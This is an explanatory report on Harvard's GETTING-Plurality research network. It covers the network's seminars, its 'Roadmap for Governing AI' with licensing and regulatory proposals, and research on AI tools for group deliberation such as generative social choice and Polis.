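# Harvard's GETTING-Plurality seminars on the democratic governance of AI

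## What is GETTING-Plurality, and how do its seminars work?

GETTING-Plurality is a research network at Harvard University, led by the political philosopher Danielle Allen. Its full name is Governance of Emerging Technology and Technology Innovations for Next-Generation Governance through Plurality. Its members study how democracies can govern artificial intelligence and other new technologies, and use those technologies to govern themselves better. The network also runs online seminars, open to people who register, in which scholars and practitioners present work on these questions.

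Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics launched the GETTING-Plurality research network in early 2023. The Edmond J. Safra Foundation's *News of the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics* listed the launch among the center's recent activities at the start of April. In the center's launch notice, *Announcing New Research Network on the Governance of Emerging Technologies through Plurality*, the founders wrote that AI and "decentralized social technologies" had brought society to a "constitutional moment". In American constitutional theory, that phrase means a rare period when a people remakes its basic rules.

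The founders wanted new rules now because they believed that democracies must learn to govern emerging technologies to remain democracies, and that these technologies make new ways of governing possible. They saw a chance to undo long-standing injustices and concentrations of power, but also risks of catastrophe and exploitation equal to or worse than those of the twentieth century. They gave little argument for these claims, which is normal in a launch notice. The two reasons do match what the network went on to discuss. Of the seven works known from its paper seminars, three are about controlling technology and the companies behind it, and four are about using technology to help people cooperate, make decisions or prove who they are.

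Four areas of work came first:

- the ethics and governance of generative foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT
- fairer ownership and governance by digital means
- strategies for US agencies, multinational agencies and global regulators, both for innovating with technology and for governing it
- "next-generation deliberation", meaning new ways for citizens to reason together about public questions

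### Plurality and "How AI Fails Us"

Plurality, in the network's sense, is the view that intelligence takes many forms and is social, so technology should help different people cooperate rather than replace them with one system. "How AI Fails Us", a 2021 paper by Divya Siddarth, Daron Acemoglu, Danielle Allen, Glen Weyl and colleagues, is an early statement of this view. Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, became a senior advisor to the network.

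They criticized a research program they called "actually existing AI", which aims to build large autonomous systems that outperform people in more and more fields. They thought the program rests on a mistaken view of intelligence as something a single machine could have by itself, when in their view intelligence is social and relational. They argued from this that the program is unproductive, because researchers who measure progress by how well a machine replicates a human will end up building replacements for people instead of tools that help them. They also argued that it is dangerous, because it tends to put power, resources and decisions in the hands of an engineering elite. As alternatives, they pointed to personal computers, the internet, Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments in digital democracy, and they asked researchers and funders to shift their attention to work of that kind.

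The first complaint is now hard to maintain in its 2021 form. The paper came out about a year before ChatGPT, and general-purpose systems have since become productive across many fields. A defender could reply that the complaint was about being productive for society at large, which is a different question from how capable the systems are. The complaint about power doesn't depend on the technology failing. If anything, it gets stronger as the systems improve, because whoever controls them then controls more.

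It is also a little unclear whether the network means the idea to cover artificial intelligence. In 2023 the founders wrote of the plural nature of human and "(possibly)" artificial intelligence. *GETTING-Plurality Research Network*, a description by MINT Lab, the research group of the philosopher and network member Seth Lazar, leaves out the "possibly". The Ash Center, the network's present home, now mentions only human intelligence. These differences may only reflect editing, but they matter for the argument. Even if human intelligence is plural because people differ and depend on each other, it doesn't follow that machine intelligence must be plural too.

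Weyl uses the word more broadly. In the preface to *Plurality*, an openly co-written book that he brought to one of the seminars, plurality means a "symbiotic relationship between democracy and collaborative technology". The Ash Center's *GETTING-Plurality* announcement of that seminar reprints the preface, which also explains a pun on the Mandarin word 數位, meaning both "digital" and "plural".

### From the Safra Center to the Allen Lab

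The network was at the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics for its first months, and many descriptions still place it there. The center's *2022-2023 Annual Report* includes it in the Justice, Health & Democracy Impact Initiative, a program for turning research into policy. Allen directed the center from 2015 until the summer of 2023. Eric Beerbohm, a Harvard professor of government, took over on July 1 of that year.

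The network is now part of the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation, which Allen directs. The lab belongs to the Ash Center for Democratic Governance and Innovation at the Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of public policy. Neither center seems to have published a date for the move. The Allen Lab hosted a conference that the network convened on May 8, 2024, according to the Ash Center's *Conference on the Political Economy of AI*, so the move had probably happened by then.

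In November 2026, the Ash Center's Allen Lab page listed Allen and Sarah Hubbard, the lab's associate director for technology and democracy, as leaders. Allison Stanger, a professor of international politics at Middlebury College, was co-director from February 2024 to January 2026. The page also listed 27 members and three graduate students, including Lazar, Weyl, the security technologist Bruce Schneier, the lawyer Puja Ohlhaver and Mathias Risse, who directs Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy.

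Some members work in the industry that the network wants to govern, including at Microsoft, Meta and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. A former member, Zoë Hitzig, later worked as a research scientist at OpenAI. Microsoft Research was a partner at the launch and is listed among the Safra Center's benefactors for 2022-23. These ties are relevant to the network's proposals about corporate power, but they don't show that companies steer its work. The lab has also promoted "public AI", meaning publicly run alternatives to corporate systems, as a counterweight to corporate concentration.

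As of late 2026, the lab's technology program is active, and much of its recent work concerns American elections and local government. In the fall it published a field report on AI in the midterm elections and a commentary on California's new law on public deliberation. Its earlier work includes a survey of the civic technology that Massachusetts towns use. None of the newest items on its page comes from a paper seminar, so it is unclear whether that series is still running.

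### The November 2023 summit

The network's earliest event with a firm date is a one-day meeting on November 7, 2023. According to the Ash Center's *Summit on AI and Democracy*, it had lightning talks and breakout groups on three topics: how AI and similar technologies could help or harm democracy, how to give the public more say in AI development, and which new tools might support democracy and collective intelligence. Allen, Stanger, Weyl, Schneier and Lazar presented. So did the internet-law scholar Jonathan Zittrain, the political theorist Hélène Landemore, Deep Ganguli of the AI company Anthropic, and Siddarth, who co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public input into AI. The Ash Center posted the topics, the presenters' names and some photographs, but no account of what anyone said.

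### Two kinds of seminar

The Research Workshop is the more academic of the network's two formats. Each session lasts 75 minutes and takes place on Zoom. The organizers circulate one paper beforehand and expect attendees to have read it. The author presents it briefly, a commentator responds, and then the whole group discusses it. The stated aim is to build a scholarly community across disciplines and to support new work on the democratic potential or governance of emerging technologies. The readings varied. Weyl assigned three chapters of his book, while Lilian Coral of the think tank New America brought an essay on what AI policy could learn from the Human Genome Project.

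In all six workshops with a known commentator, either the presenter or the commentator came from the network, and the other came from outside it. Stanger, for example, responded to Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology studies, and the Stanford philosopher Rob Reich responded to a paper Allen presented. This is a sensible way to get criticism of the network's own ideas, at least if the commentators disagreed with the authors, but for most sessions there is no way to check whether they did.

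The webinars last an hour and need no preparation. Each speaker gives a short talk, and then the audience asks questions. The network ran them with Connection Science, an MIT initiative led by the computational scientist Alex "Sandy" Pentland. The organizers wrote in the announcement of one webinar, the Ash Center's *AI and the 2024 Elections*, that they wanted to give policymakers and students up-to-date knowledge about AI's effects on society and democracy. The speakers are therefore a more mixed group, including Sarah Roth-Gaudette, who runs the digital-rights organization Fight for the Future.

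### Which sessions took place

The table lists the sessions that can be confirmed. If it gives no recording for a session, the Ash Center may have one that it has not made public.

| Date | Format | Speakers | Commentator | Paper or topic | Public recording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 13, 2024 | Research Workshop | Puja Ohlhaver | Judith Donath | "Compressed to 0: The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood" | None known |
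| Unknown | Research Workshop | Danielle Allen | Rob Reich | "A Roadmap for Governing AI" | Yes |
| Unknown | Research Workshop | Ariel Procaccia | Divya Siddarth | "Generative Social Choice" | None known |
| Unknown | Research Workshop | Glen Weyl | Sandy Pentland | *Plurality* (three chapters) | None known |
| Unknown | Research Workshop | Sheila Jasanoff | Allison Stanger | "Sovereigns and Subjects in the Digital Age" | None known |
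| Unknown | Research Workshop | Lilian Coral | Anna Lewis | "A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration" | None known |
| Unknown, probably 2025 or later | Research Workshop | Glen Weyl, Luke Thorburn, Emillie de Keulenaar | Unknown | "Prosocial Media" | None known |
| Unknown, probably early 2024 | Webinar with MIT | Bruce Schneier, Sarah Roth-Gaudette, Tobin South | None | AI and the future of privacy | Yes |
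| May 2024 | Webinar with MIT | Danielle Allen, Sandy Pentland, Nate Persily | None | AI and the 2024 elections | Yes, with a written summary |
| Late 2024 | Webinar of the Allen Lab | Danielle Allen, Nate Persily, Bruce Schneier | None | The role of AI in the 2024 elections, looking back | Yes, with a written summary |
| Unknown | Webinar, host uncertain | Danielle Allen, Sandy Pentland, Shayne Longpre, Gabriele Mazzini | None | Introduction to AI and public policy | Yes |

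The dates are the weakest part of this record because most of the Ash Center's event pages give a time of day but no date. Only one paper workshop has a firm date, and its year is inferred. The Ash Center's *GETTING-Plurality* notice for Ohlhaver's session gives the date as Thursday, June 13, without a year, and 2024 is the only year since the launch in which June 13 fell on a Thursday.

Public information doesn't show for certain which session came first. Ohlhaver's is the earliest paper workshop with a date, but the organizers called it "our next session", which suggests that others came before it. The privacy webinar probably preceded the elections webinar, because an older version of the Ash Center's *Allen Lab* page seems to list the lab's resources from newest to oldest, and the privacy recording is further down.

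No paper workshop can be confirmed for 2023. The Safra Center's annual report lists twelve events, none of them a session of the network. This is weak evidence that no workshop took place, because the center presented the list as a small sample of more than 30 events. The last event listed was in April 2023, weeks after the launch, so a workshop that fall would not appear.

The latest session with a known date is the second elections webinar, held at the end of 2024. In the Ash Center's *The Role of AI in the 2024 Elections* (2024), Hubbard credits it to the Allen Lab and mentions neither the network nor MIT, so it may not strictly belong to the series. Among the paper workshops, the one on "Prosocial Media" is the most likely to be the latest, since that paper came out in 2025, though Jasanoff's or Coral's could be later. The only record of the "Prosocial Media" session is an entry in a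 directory of civic technology, the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Prosocial Media with Glen Weyl, Luke Thorburn, and Emillie de Keulenaar*, which lists no event date or commentator.

The Ash Center's *Introduction to AI and Public Policy* is also hard to place, because its recording page names four speakers but no host. Pentland's presence and the run of short talks suggest that it belongs with the MIT webinars. The Ash Center's *Advancements in Global AI Policy* may belong there too, but this is too uncertain to include it in the table.

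Every webinar in the table also has a recording, but among the paper workshops only Allen's does. It is on the Ash Center's page *GETTING-Plurality — “A Roadmap for Governing AI”*, which has no transcript or summary. The organizers told people registering for Weyl's and Ohlhaver's sessions that the sessions would be recorded. For Jasanoff's session, they left out that line and asked people to keep their cameras on if they could, as the Ash Center's *GETTING-Plurality Research Workshop* notice shows, and they did the same for Coral's. Not recording a seminar is reasonable, since people may speak more freely about new work. Without a recording, though, outsiders can read Ohlhaver's evidence on proof of personhood (methods of showing that an online account belongs to one unique human being) but not the reply from Donath, a scholar of online identity.

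## How does the network think AI should be governed?

The network set out its position most fully in *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024), which Allen presented at the only workshop with a public recording. The paper criticizes governments for treating AI mostly as a source of harms to prevent and punish. It argues that they should first decide what technology is for, and then spend much more on public goods, skilled staff and democracy. Rob Reich of Stanford was the commentator at the workshop, but any objections he raised are only in the video.

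Allen, Hubbard and colleagues released the preprint in January 2024 and the journal version, *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, in 2025, with Omoaholo Omoakhalen as a seventh author. In the 2025 abstract, they count 17 recommendations, one more than the preprint lists, and argue more openly that Allen's political philosophy suits AI better than the frameworks countries now use. The journal version also seems to draw on a review of more countries. The preprint covers China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Allen said in the Harvard Kennedy School podcast *AI can make governing better instead of worse* (2025) that the published review also covered Israel, Brazil and Africa.

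### Which risks count

Allen and colleagues distinguish capabilities risks, which come from an AI system itself, from interaction risks, which arise when people and institutions start to depend on it. Their example is a program that helps judges decide on bail. If its makers trained it on racially biased records, it will reproduce the bias, which is a capabilities risk. If judges leave more and more decisions to it, the public may stop regarding the courts as legitimate, which is an interaction risk. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Better data might remove the bias, but relying on even a perfectly fair program could still weaken the courts' legitimacy.

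They also distinguish harm to individuals from harm to organizations and whole societies. Coal mining hurt miners, but it also gave billions of people more material security and heated the climate, and a rule based only on harm to miners would ignore most of these effects. They argue that current risk frameworks are based heavily on the rules for research on human subjects, and so focus on individuals. This leaves out, for example, the growing gap in power between the public and the people who run and finance technology companies.

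Their wider list has room for existential risks, meaning events that could threaten the survival of all humanity. Researchers who worry about those risks and researchers who study present harms, such as biased software, often treat each other as rivals for policymakers' attention. Allen and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. Existing agencies can handle discrimination and fraud, and a new body can watch for dangerous capabilities, so to them the problem is how to divide up the work. (They aren't neutral in the dispute: they write that people who predict extreme risks have "taken cues from science fiction".)

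This is mostly right about mandates, since a labor regulator doesn't need a view on extinction to do its job. But dividing the work does not settle how much money and political effort each part should get, and some measures reduce one risk while making another worse. Open-source models, which anyone can download and change, spread power but also give bad actors more tools. The paper calls for a global accord against "unregulated release to open source" but says little about how that fits with its aim of making power less concentrated.

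### What existing rules leave out

The paper found that countries mostly extend to AI the values they already govern by. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require it to reflect socialist core values. The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk, bans the worst and sets conditions for other dangerous ones. Britain left AI to its existing regulators. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 put national security and economic competitiveness first, with added commitments on equity. Japan seems the closest to what the paper advocates, because its government has concentrated on using AI to promote principles such as human dignity rather than on restricting AI to protect them. At the time, Japan had no rules directly limiting the use of AI. Allen discussed Japan again in the podcast and said one could almost call its picture of well-being "communitarian".

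They discuss the EU's law in the most detail. They call its list of high-risk uses impressive, but object that the law often ignores the harm from making the technology, such as terrible working conditions, fails to ban some dangerous uses of facial recognition, and has no plan for capabilities that nobody has seen yet. They were working from an earlier draft, though. The final law of 2024 also puts duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, so the objection about unseen capabilities is now somewhat weaker.

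Their more general complaint, which doesn't depend on the draft, is that privacy, accountability and transparency can guide a government in protecting a person but give it little idea of where society as a whole should be heading.

### Power-sharing liberalism

The alternative comes from Allen's book *Justice by Means of Democracy* (2023). It starts from a distinction that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin named. Negative liberties are freedoms from interference, such as privacy and free expression. Positive liberties are freedoms to do things, and for Allen the important ones are political: voting, running for office and having a hand in a community's decisions. Power-sharing liberalism gives both the same weight. Allen and colleagues apply it to technology in four propositions:

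1. Technology ought to advance human flourishing.
2. Flourishing requires autonomy, because people need to chart their own course in life.
3. Autonomy requires democracy, because people live under shared rules and don't govern themselves unless they can help to shape those rules.
4. Autonomy also requires a material basis, meaning an economy that gives everyone a productive place and shares power between workers and owners of capital.

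The reasoning is older than the Roadmap. In 2023 Allen, Siddarth, Weyl and three others wrote the white paper "Ethics of Decentralized Social Technologies", whose examples included Web3 (services that run on blockchains) and the Fediverse (independent social networks that exchange posts with each other). Kinney Zalesne and Nick Pyati then explained the white paper's "four-step logic" in *Putting Flourishing First*, a short brief from the Ash Center. The Roadmap reuses material from both, and its four propositions are probably the same four steps or close to them.

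From the white paper the authors also took five values, which are supposed to say what democracy needs beyond elections:

- difference without domination, so that people can differ without some groups controlling others
- self-determination for individuals and communities
- egalitarian pluralism
- the capacity to connect and coordinate
- collective ownership of the assets that shared governance needs

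The first proposition doesn't by itself tell anyone which policy to choose, because both the Biden and Trump administrations can accept its goal. New America, the think tank where Coral works, noted in its 2025 advice to the government that President Trump's executive order on AI aims at "human flourishing", and argued that much of the Biden order, which Trump had revoked, served the same aim.

The argument depends mostly on the third proposition, which is also easier to dispute. One vote among many millions gives a person almost no control over the rules, so a critic could say that democracy protects autonomy mainly by making it harder for governments to abuse people, which brings the argument back to negative liberty. Allen and colleagues could answer that an equal share in a decision matters even if it rarely changes the result, because without it somebody else is deciding for you. That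 is plausible, but it only supports a right to take part in politics. To apply it to AI, they also need the claim that a few companies now make decisions that shape common life as much as laws do. They assert this more than they argue for it, though it has become easier to believe since 2024.

### The six tasks

The authors set governments six tasks, and the preprint's 16 recommendations fall under them.

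| Task | Recommendations |
| --- | --- |
| Blocking and mitigating harms | Look at systemic risks as well as individual ones; give existing agencies the staff to apply existing rights law to AI; set up an AI regulatory body that coordinates across agencies |
| Seeing and mastering new capabilities | Oversee frontier labs, including by red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave); have the Department of Energy invest in public computing power |
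| Blocking bad actors | Make AI systems more transparent and easier to audit; cooperate with other countries on security incidents and ethical guidelines; invest in security; redesign the digital ecosystem to limit and identify synthetic content |
| Steering toward public goods | Give opportunities as much attention as harms; look for them in health, climate, democracy and the economy; fund research publicly |
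| Building human capital | Expect technical graduates to do a period of national service; put people with training in ethics on government AI teams |
| Strengthening democratic steering | Adopt ranked-choice or approval voting and nonpartisan primaries; fund digital civic tools inside government |

The paper's case for voting reform follows from its third proposition. The paper proposes moving power over technology from companies to public agencies, which only helps if the agencies answer to the public. It also suggests that different voting rules might discourage negative campaigning and so reduce the damage from bots and AI-generated smears. The discussion calls for political scientists to keep studying such reforms, but the list of recommendations includes adopting them, without that caution.

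### From premise to license

The case for licensing starts from the third proposition, that people are autonomous only if they share in the decisions that shape their lives. Companies make some of those decisions when they train and release new models. Allen and colleagues therefore want the regulatory body to license any lab whose research is likely to introduce new capabilities. Licensed labs would have to meet standards for security and for testing their models during training, before release and afterwards. The regulator would set the conditions for releasing a model with new capabilities. The Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security would run their own tests on government-funded computers so that they wouldn't have to rely on the companies' claims.

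Oddly, the proposal for a license appears only in the discussion. The formal recommendations call for "oversight to frontier labs", which could mean much less. It is also unclear how much the proposal draws on the philosophy, since someone who cared only about safety could support it too. The idea of shared power adds the demand that the licensing agency answer to voters and not depend on private firms for its computers.

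The proposal built on Biden's executive order, which required companies with very large amounts of computing power to register with the Commerce Department. It would have given the department licensing authority as well. Because the order is no longer in force, licensing would need a new legal basis.

The idea has lasted longer than the order. In the podcast, Allen said that frontier companies should need licenses, as national laboratories do, and should report closely on what they discover. By 2026, industry was proposing something similar. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic has proposed a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's that would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails, while the evaluator OpenAI proposed would have no power to block anything. Anthropic's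 proposal is close to the Roadmap's release conditions but covers only deployment, whereas Allen and colleagues would also license the research.

For products with little risk, they suggest much lighter oversight. Developers would declare their own tools low-risk and seek a certificate from an independent board with industry support, and the regulator would audit the board's catalog. They also want governments to use antitrust law, and they suggest experiments inside the companies, such as giving members of the public seats on boards. They learned from the changes to OpenAI's nonprofit board how hard it is for a lab to serve both a mission and its investors.

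Internationally, they propose an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Member states would pledge not to be the first to use AI weapons against another country's civilians or critical infrastructure, and would keep sovereignty over AI at home. Another of their models is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets global policy on money laundering. This model is probably more practical, because the task force already deals with both governments and private firms.

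### Advice to two administrations

Parts of the Roadmap came from three memos the network had already sent to the White House. They responded to a May 2023 call from the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) for public comment on a national AI strategy, *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The Ash Center's *GETTING-Plurality Comments to White House OSTP on National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the memos. One was about strengthening democracy. Another, on national security, set out "hazard tiers" for different categories of AI and ways to organize regulation. The third, written with New America, was about economic growth and good jobs.

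When the Trump administration asked for advice on an AI Action Plan in 2025, the GETTING-Plurality Research Network tailored its arguments to the administration. Its members praised Trump's 2019 executive order on AI. They presented public computing power as "a national security imperative" that would reduce dependence on a few private firms and help the country compete with China. They asked the government to keep the US AI Safety Institute, hire more technical experts and lead a system of global standards like the Financial Action Task Force's. They also repeated, almost word for word, the Roadmap's call for national service by technical graduates, and added a proposal for a works program for people who lose their jobs to AI.

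The comment leaves out licenses for frontier labs, a new regulatory body, voting reform and any mention of power-sharing liberalism. The network did ask for enforceable global standards and compulsory testing of some high-risk applications, but on domestic regulation in general, its members only asked the government to "consider whether a regulatory framework is necessary".

This may just be tact, since an administration that had revoked Biden's order was unlikely to create a new regulator. Still, the missing proposals would have moved the most power from companies to the public. Much of what remained, such as research funding and staff training, would appeal to people with no interest in the philosophy.

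The Ash Center has also posted two narrower submissions from the network, one commenting on a 2025 plan for national AI research and development and the other on updating the Privacy Act of 1974.

### The Human Genome Project as a model

In an essay that the Ash Center excerpted for her workshop, Lilian Coral objects to talking about AI as if it were a nuclear weapon. She blames a letter in which the heads of leading AI companies compared the risk of extinction from AI to that of nuclear war. She thinks the comparison made AI harder to regulate and led countries to stockpile resources in a contest for supremacy. She would rather follow the Human Genome Project, in which governments, led by the United States, worked together for 13 years from 1990 to map human DNA.

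Coral dates the letter to March 2023, which seems to be a mistake. The statement on extinction came out at the end of May that year. A different well-known open letter, from March, called for a pause in training the most powerful models.

Coral's argument is awkward for the Roadmap, which borrows repeatedly from nuclear policy, including a no-first-use pledge and an IAEA for AI. But it borrows institutions of control, which don't have to lead to hoarding. The real IAEA also helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Her claim about causes is doubtful too, because governments had commercial and military reasons to compete over AI whatever metaphor anyone used.

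The genome comparison works best for public investment. The Human Genome Project showed that governments can pay for research together, publish the results for everyone and fund work on the ethics alongside the science. The commentator, Anna Lewis, is a bioethicist who studies the ethical, legal and social implications of genomics, so she was well placed to judge the comparison, but the Ash Center has published nothing about what she said.

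The comparison is much weaker on incentives and danger. The genome project had an agreed goal and an end point, and public money paid for most of it. But AI research has no end point, and private companies fund most of the frontier work and gain by staying ahead of each other. It is also hard to hurt anyone with a map of the genome alone, while the network's members worry about models that help people attack power grids or develop biological weapons. Sharing those models with everyone would increase the danger. A government could reasonably follow the genome project for medical research and nuclear practice for the most dangerous models. The Roadmap allows for both, since it treats public goods and dangerous capabilities as separate tasks.

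### Innovation, capture and priorities

Some critics would reject much of this program outright. *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, sorts common worries about AI by the kind of policy they need, and lists mass unemployment and stronger tech monopolies among those that need no new policies. If that is right, the fourth proposition is much less urgent.

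Allen answered in the podcast that businesses do best under a stable rule of law, and that democracy encourages innovation "because freedom is a spur of innovation". That may well be true of democracy, but it doesn't show that a license would be cheap. Mark Fagan, the Harvard lecturer who appeared with her, more readily admitted "a fundamental tension" between fostering innovation and protecting citizens.

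*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) takes a position in between, advising governments to avoid overregulation for now while building the ability to regulate competently later. This would keep the Roadmap's hiring plans and probably postpone the license. The compromise is attractive if governments get enough warning before a dangerous capability appears, but providing that warning is a major purpose of the license.

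A central regulator may also end up serving the industry. *Society-oriented AI governance* cites this risk, along with slow procedures and bottlenecks, as a reason to prefer government as an equal partner of the other groups involved. Fagan said that the first American regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, began as a way to protect the railroads, not the public. He was arguing for regulation, because it gave the industry stability, but the outcome he described is close to what Allen would want to avoid. A license could have the same effect if small competitors can't afford to comply.

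ARI, an advocacy group, accepts that developers' expertise should inform federal rules but insists that developers must not set safety standards alone. The Roadmap's certification board for low-risk tools comes close to letting them do so, although the regulator's audits would help. The Roadmap also relies on independent government testing, and says its democratic reforms are partly meant to protect lawmaking from capture by technology companies. These protections are sensible, but changing how Americans vote could take decades, and the regulator would be at work long before then.

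The paper lists Microsoft among the network's funders and gives the authors' competing interests as "not applicable". Licenses can protect established firms, so it would have been better to discuss the possible conflict, even though a plan to license frontier labs doesn't obviously benefit a company that invests in them.

The preprint's 16 recommendations run from deepfakes to party primaries, with no costs, deadlines or order of importance. That breadth fits the preprint's view that governments have defined the problem too narrowly, but an official with the budget for only three would get no help in choosing them. Allen came closer to setting priorities in the podcast. The Harvard Kennedy School lists three recommendations from her: license the leading AI firms, support a "people's bid" to buy TikTok and rebuild it as a healthier platform, and set up AI offices in state governments. Only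 the licensing proposal has a clear counterpart in the preprint.

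## Can technology help large groups decide together?

The Roadmap asks governments to fund digital civic tools, and three of the Research Workshops covered such tools. Ariel Procaccia, a computer scientist at Harvard, presented a method for condensing many people's opinions into a few statements that represent them fairly. Glen Weyl discussed the book *Plurality*. In another session, he, Luke Thorburn and Emillie de Keulenaar presented a plan for a different kind of social media. All four think technology can help large groups decide together. There is decent evidence that it can help people find out what a large group thinks, but much less that it can settle a dispute.

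### Generative social choice

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, normally starts from a fixed list of options. In the 2016 Brexit referendum, for example, nobody could vote for a compromise between staying in the European Union and making a clean break, even if a compromise would have been more popular. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz, Procaccia and colleagues tried to remove this limit with a large language model.

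The model has two jobs. It writes candidate statements that a group of people might endorse, and it predicts how each person would rate a statement, using what that person wrote in a survey. An ordinary algorithm then picks the final set, or slate. For 100 people and five statements, it works like this:

1. Look for the statement with the highest possible 20th-best rating, so that at least 20 people like it as much as possible.
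2. Add it to the slate and match it to the 20 people who like it most.
3. Set those 20 people aside and repeat with everyone else, until there are five statements.

Fish and colleagues call their fairness guarantee balanced justified representation. With n people and k statements, each statement represents n/k people. A slate breaks the guarantee if at least n/k people would all rate the same possible statement at or above a certain level, but each of them is represented by a statement they rate below that level.

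Here n/k is 20. So if 20 people would all say that the same statement captures their view "excellently", the slate must give at least one of them a statement they would rate at least that highly. A like-minded group of 40 is entitled to two statements, because one statement can represent only 20 of them and the other 20 are enough to qualify for another.

The algorithm meets this guarantee because of how it picks a statement for the first of the 20 people to get one. At that point the whole group is still waiting, so the algorithm could choose the statement that all 20 rate "excellently". If it chooses another, at least 20 people must have rated that one just as highly, including this first person. The guarantee is modest because it protects only one member of the group, as the remaining 19 are too few to claim a statement. But a stricter rule, under which no 20 people could all do better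 with some other statement, is sometimes impossible to satisfy.

All this assumes that the model makes perfect predictions and writes the best possible statements. In practice, OpenAI's GPT-4o was off by an average of 0.93 points when predicting ratings on a seven-point scale, and it put pairs of ratings in the right order 86.7% of the time. It was also bad at identifying people who might agree with each other, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm to find like-minded groups and asked the model only to write a statement for each group.

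### What the pilot found

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 US residents about abortion, choosing them to match the population by gender and vote in the 2020 election. The participants explained their views in their own words and rated five sample statements. The system used these responses to produce its own slate of three clearly pro-choice statements, one clearly pro-life statement, and one expressing unease about abortion but support for its legality in cases of special hardship.

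A new sample of 100 people then rated the slate. The researchers matched 20 people to each statement so as to make the average rating as high as possible. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two levels, and only one rated it below "well".

This good result is probably due mostly to the language model rather than the algorithm. The researchers gave GPT-4o all the participants' answers and simply asked it for five representative statements. That slate got 78 top ratings out of 100 and averaged 5.15 out of 6, against 5.31 for the algorithm's slate. To test fairness, the researchers looked for groups whose members all rated some statement from the other slate at or above a certain level, and all rated their own statement below it. A violation takes a group of 20, and the largest had five people for the algorithm's slate and nine for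 the single-prompt slate, so neither failed the test. The algorithm does give a reason to expect fairness on the next topic too, which a single prompt doesn't offer.

The paper's earlier pilot was on a much less divisive question, how far chatbots should adapt to their users. The date of Procaccia's session is unknown, so the group may have discussed that earlier version. An OpenAI grant program for democratic input to AI helped pay for the research.

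### From slates to vetoes and simulated people

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel subtitled *The Next Generation*, worked out how much the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. If its predictions can be wrong by one point in either direction, the rating a group is guaranteed may fall by two points, and they proved that no algorithm could guarantee a higher rating. In the abortion pilot the average error was close to one point, so some errors were surely larger. The formal guarantee is therefore weak in practice, even if typical results are much better than the worst case.

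They also replaced the fixed number of statements with a word limit, and built a system called PROSE that can work from any text people have written. They tested it on three sets of drug reviews and an online consultation about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. PROSE scored higher on average than four simpler methods in every case, though not always by a statistically significant margin. GPT-4o wrote the statements and also produced the scores. Boehmer and colleagues prompted it quite differently for the two tasks, which makes the scores somewhat more credible, but nobody asked the reviewers or residents whether they felt represented.

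A slate can contain statements that contradict each other, which is fine for describing opinion but not for a group that has to agree on one text. The best-known tool for reaching a single text is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts group statements from the members' opinions and chooses among them with a voting rule that favors majorities. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving minorities a veto in proportion to their size. Under this rule, 30% of the participants can block a statement if they all prefer the same set of alternatives to it and that set makes up more than 70% of all possible statements.

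"What is possible" here depends on how often the language model would produce each alternative. Chooi and colleagues admit that participants would have to accept the model as a fair source of statements. That is a lot to ask, because whoever chooses the model also affects what a minority can block. So far they have tested the rule only on voters simulated by ChatGPT. In those tests, some standard voting rules chose statements that failed the veto test by a wide margin.

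The newest paper in this line, *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026), is further from group decisions. The team, which includes Procaccia and several researchers at Meta, starts from a chatbot that consults simulated people before it answers a contested question, such as whether a country should have compulsory military service. Consulting all of them would be too slow, so an algorithm picks perhaps ten out of a thousand to represent the whole population. The algorithm did better than picking at random, but the team measured how well the chosen simulations represented the other simulations, not real people. The method might make chatbots' answers fairer, but it doesn't give anyone a say.

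### *Plurality* and Polis in Taiwan

*Plurality*, the book behind Weyl's session with Sandy Pentland, argues that democracy and technology for cooperating across differences can strengthen each other. The preface, on the Ash Center's event page, says the internet is very good at connecting distant people but has also divided them into polarized groups. The book, then, attributes the problem to how people have designed and used the technology, which is a more hopeful diagnosis than one that blames the technology itself.

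Their favorite example is Taiwan, where Audrey Tang, a co-author of the book, was digital minister. Taiwan has used Polis, an online platform on which people post short statements about a public question and vote on each other's. The software groups participants who vote alike, then looks for statements with support in every group by multiplying the groups' levels of support together. With two groups of equal size, a statement supported by everyone in one group and 30% of the other scores 0.30. A statement with 60% support in both scores 0.36 and ranks higher, although fewer people support it overall.

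Weyl, Tang and their co-authors on the social media paper credit Polis with finding compromises on divisive issues in Taiwan, including technology regulation and same-sex marriage. How much credit Polis deserves is hard to judge, because politicians still had to act on the results and Tang is not a neutral source. Polis can also find only agreement that already exists or that a participant thinks to propose. If two groups want incompatible things, the highest-scoring statement may be vague.

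### A social network that sells common ground

The goal in both *Plurality* and Polis is bridging, which means finding what people approve of across groups that usually disagree. In *Prosocial Media* (2025), Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues propose building a whole social media platform around bridging. They think that current platforms use information about people's social ties to choose posts but hide it from users, who can't tell who else has seen or accepted a post and so can easily mistake a small group's view for the general opinion.

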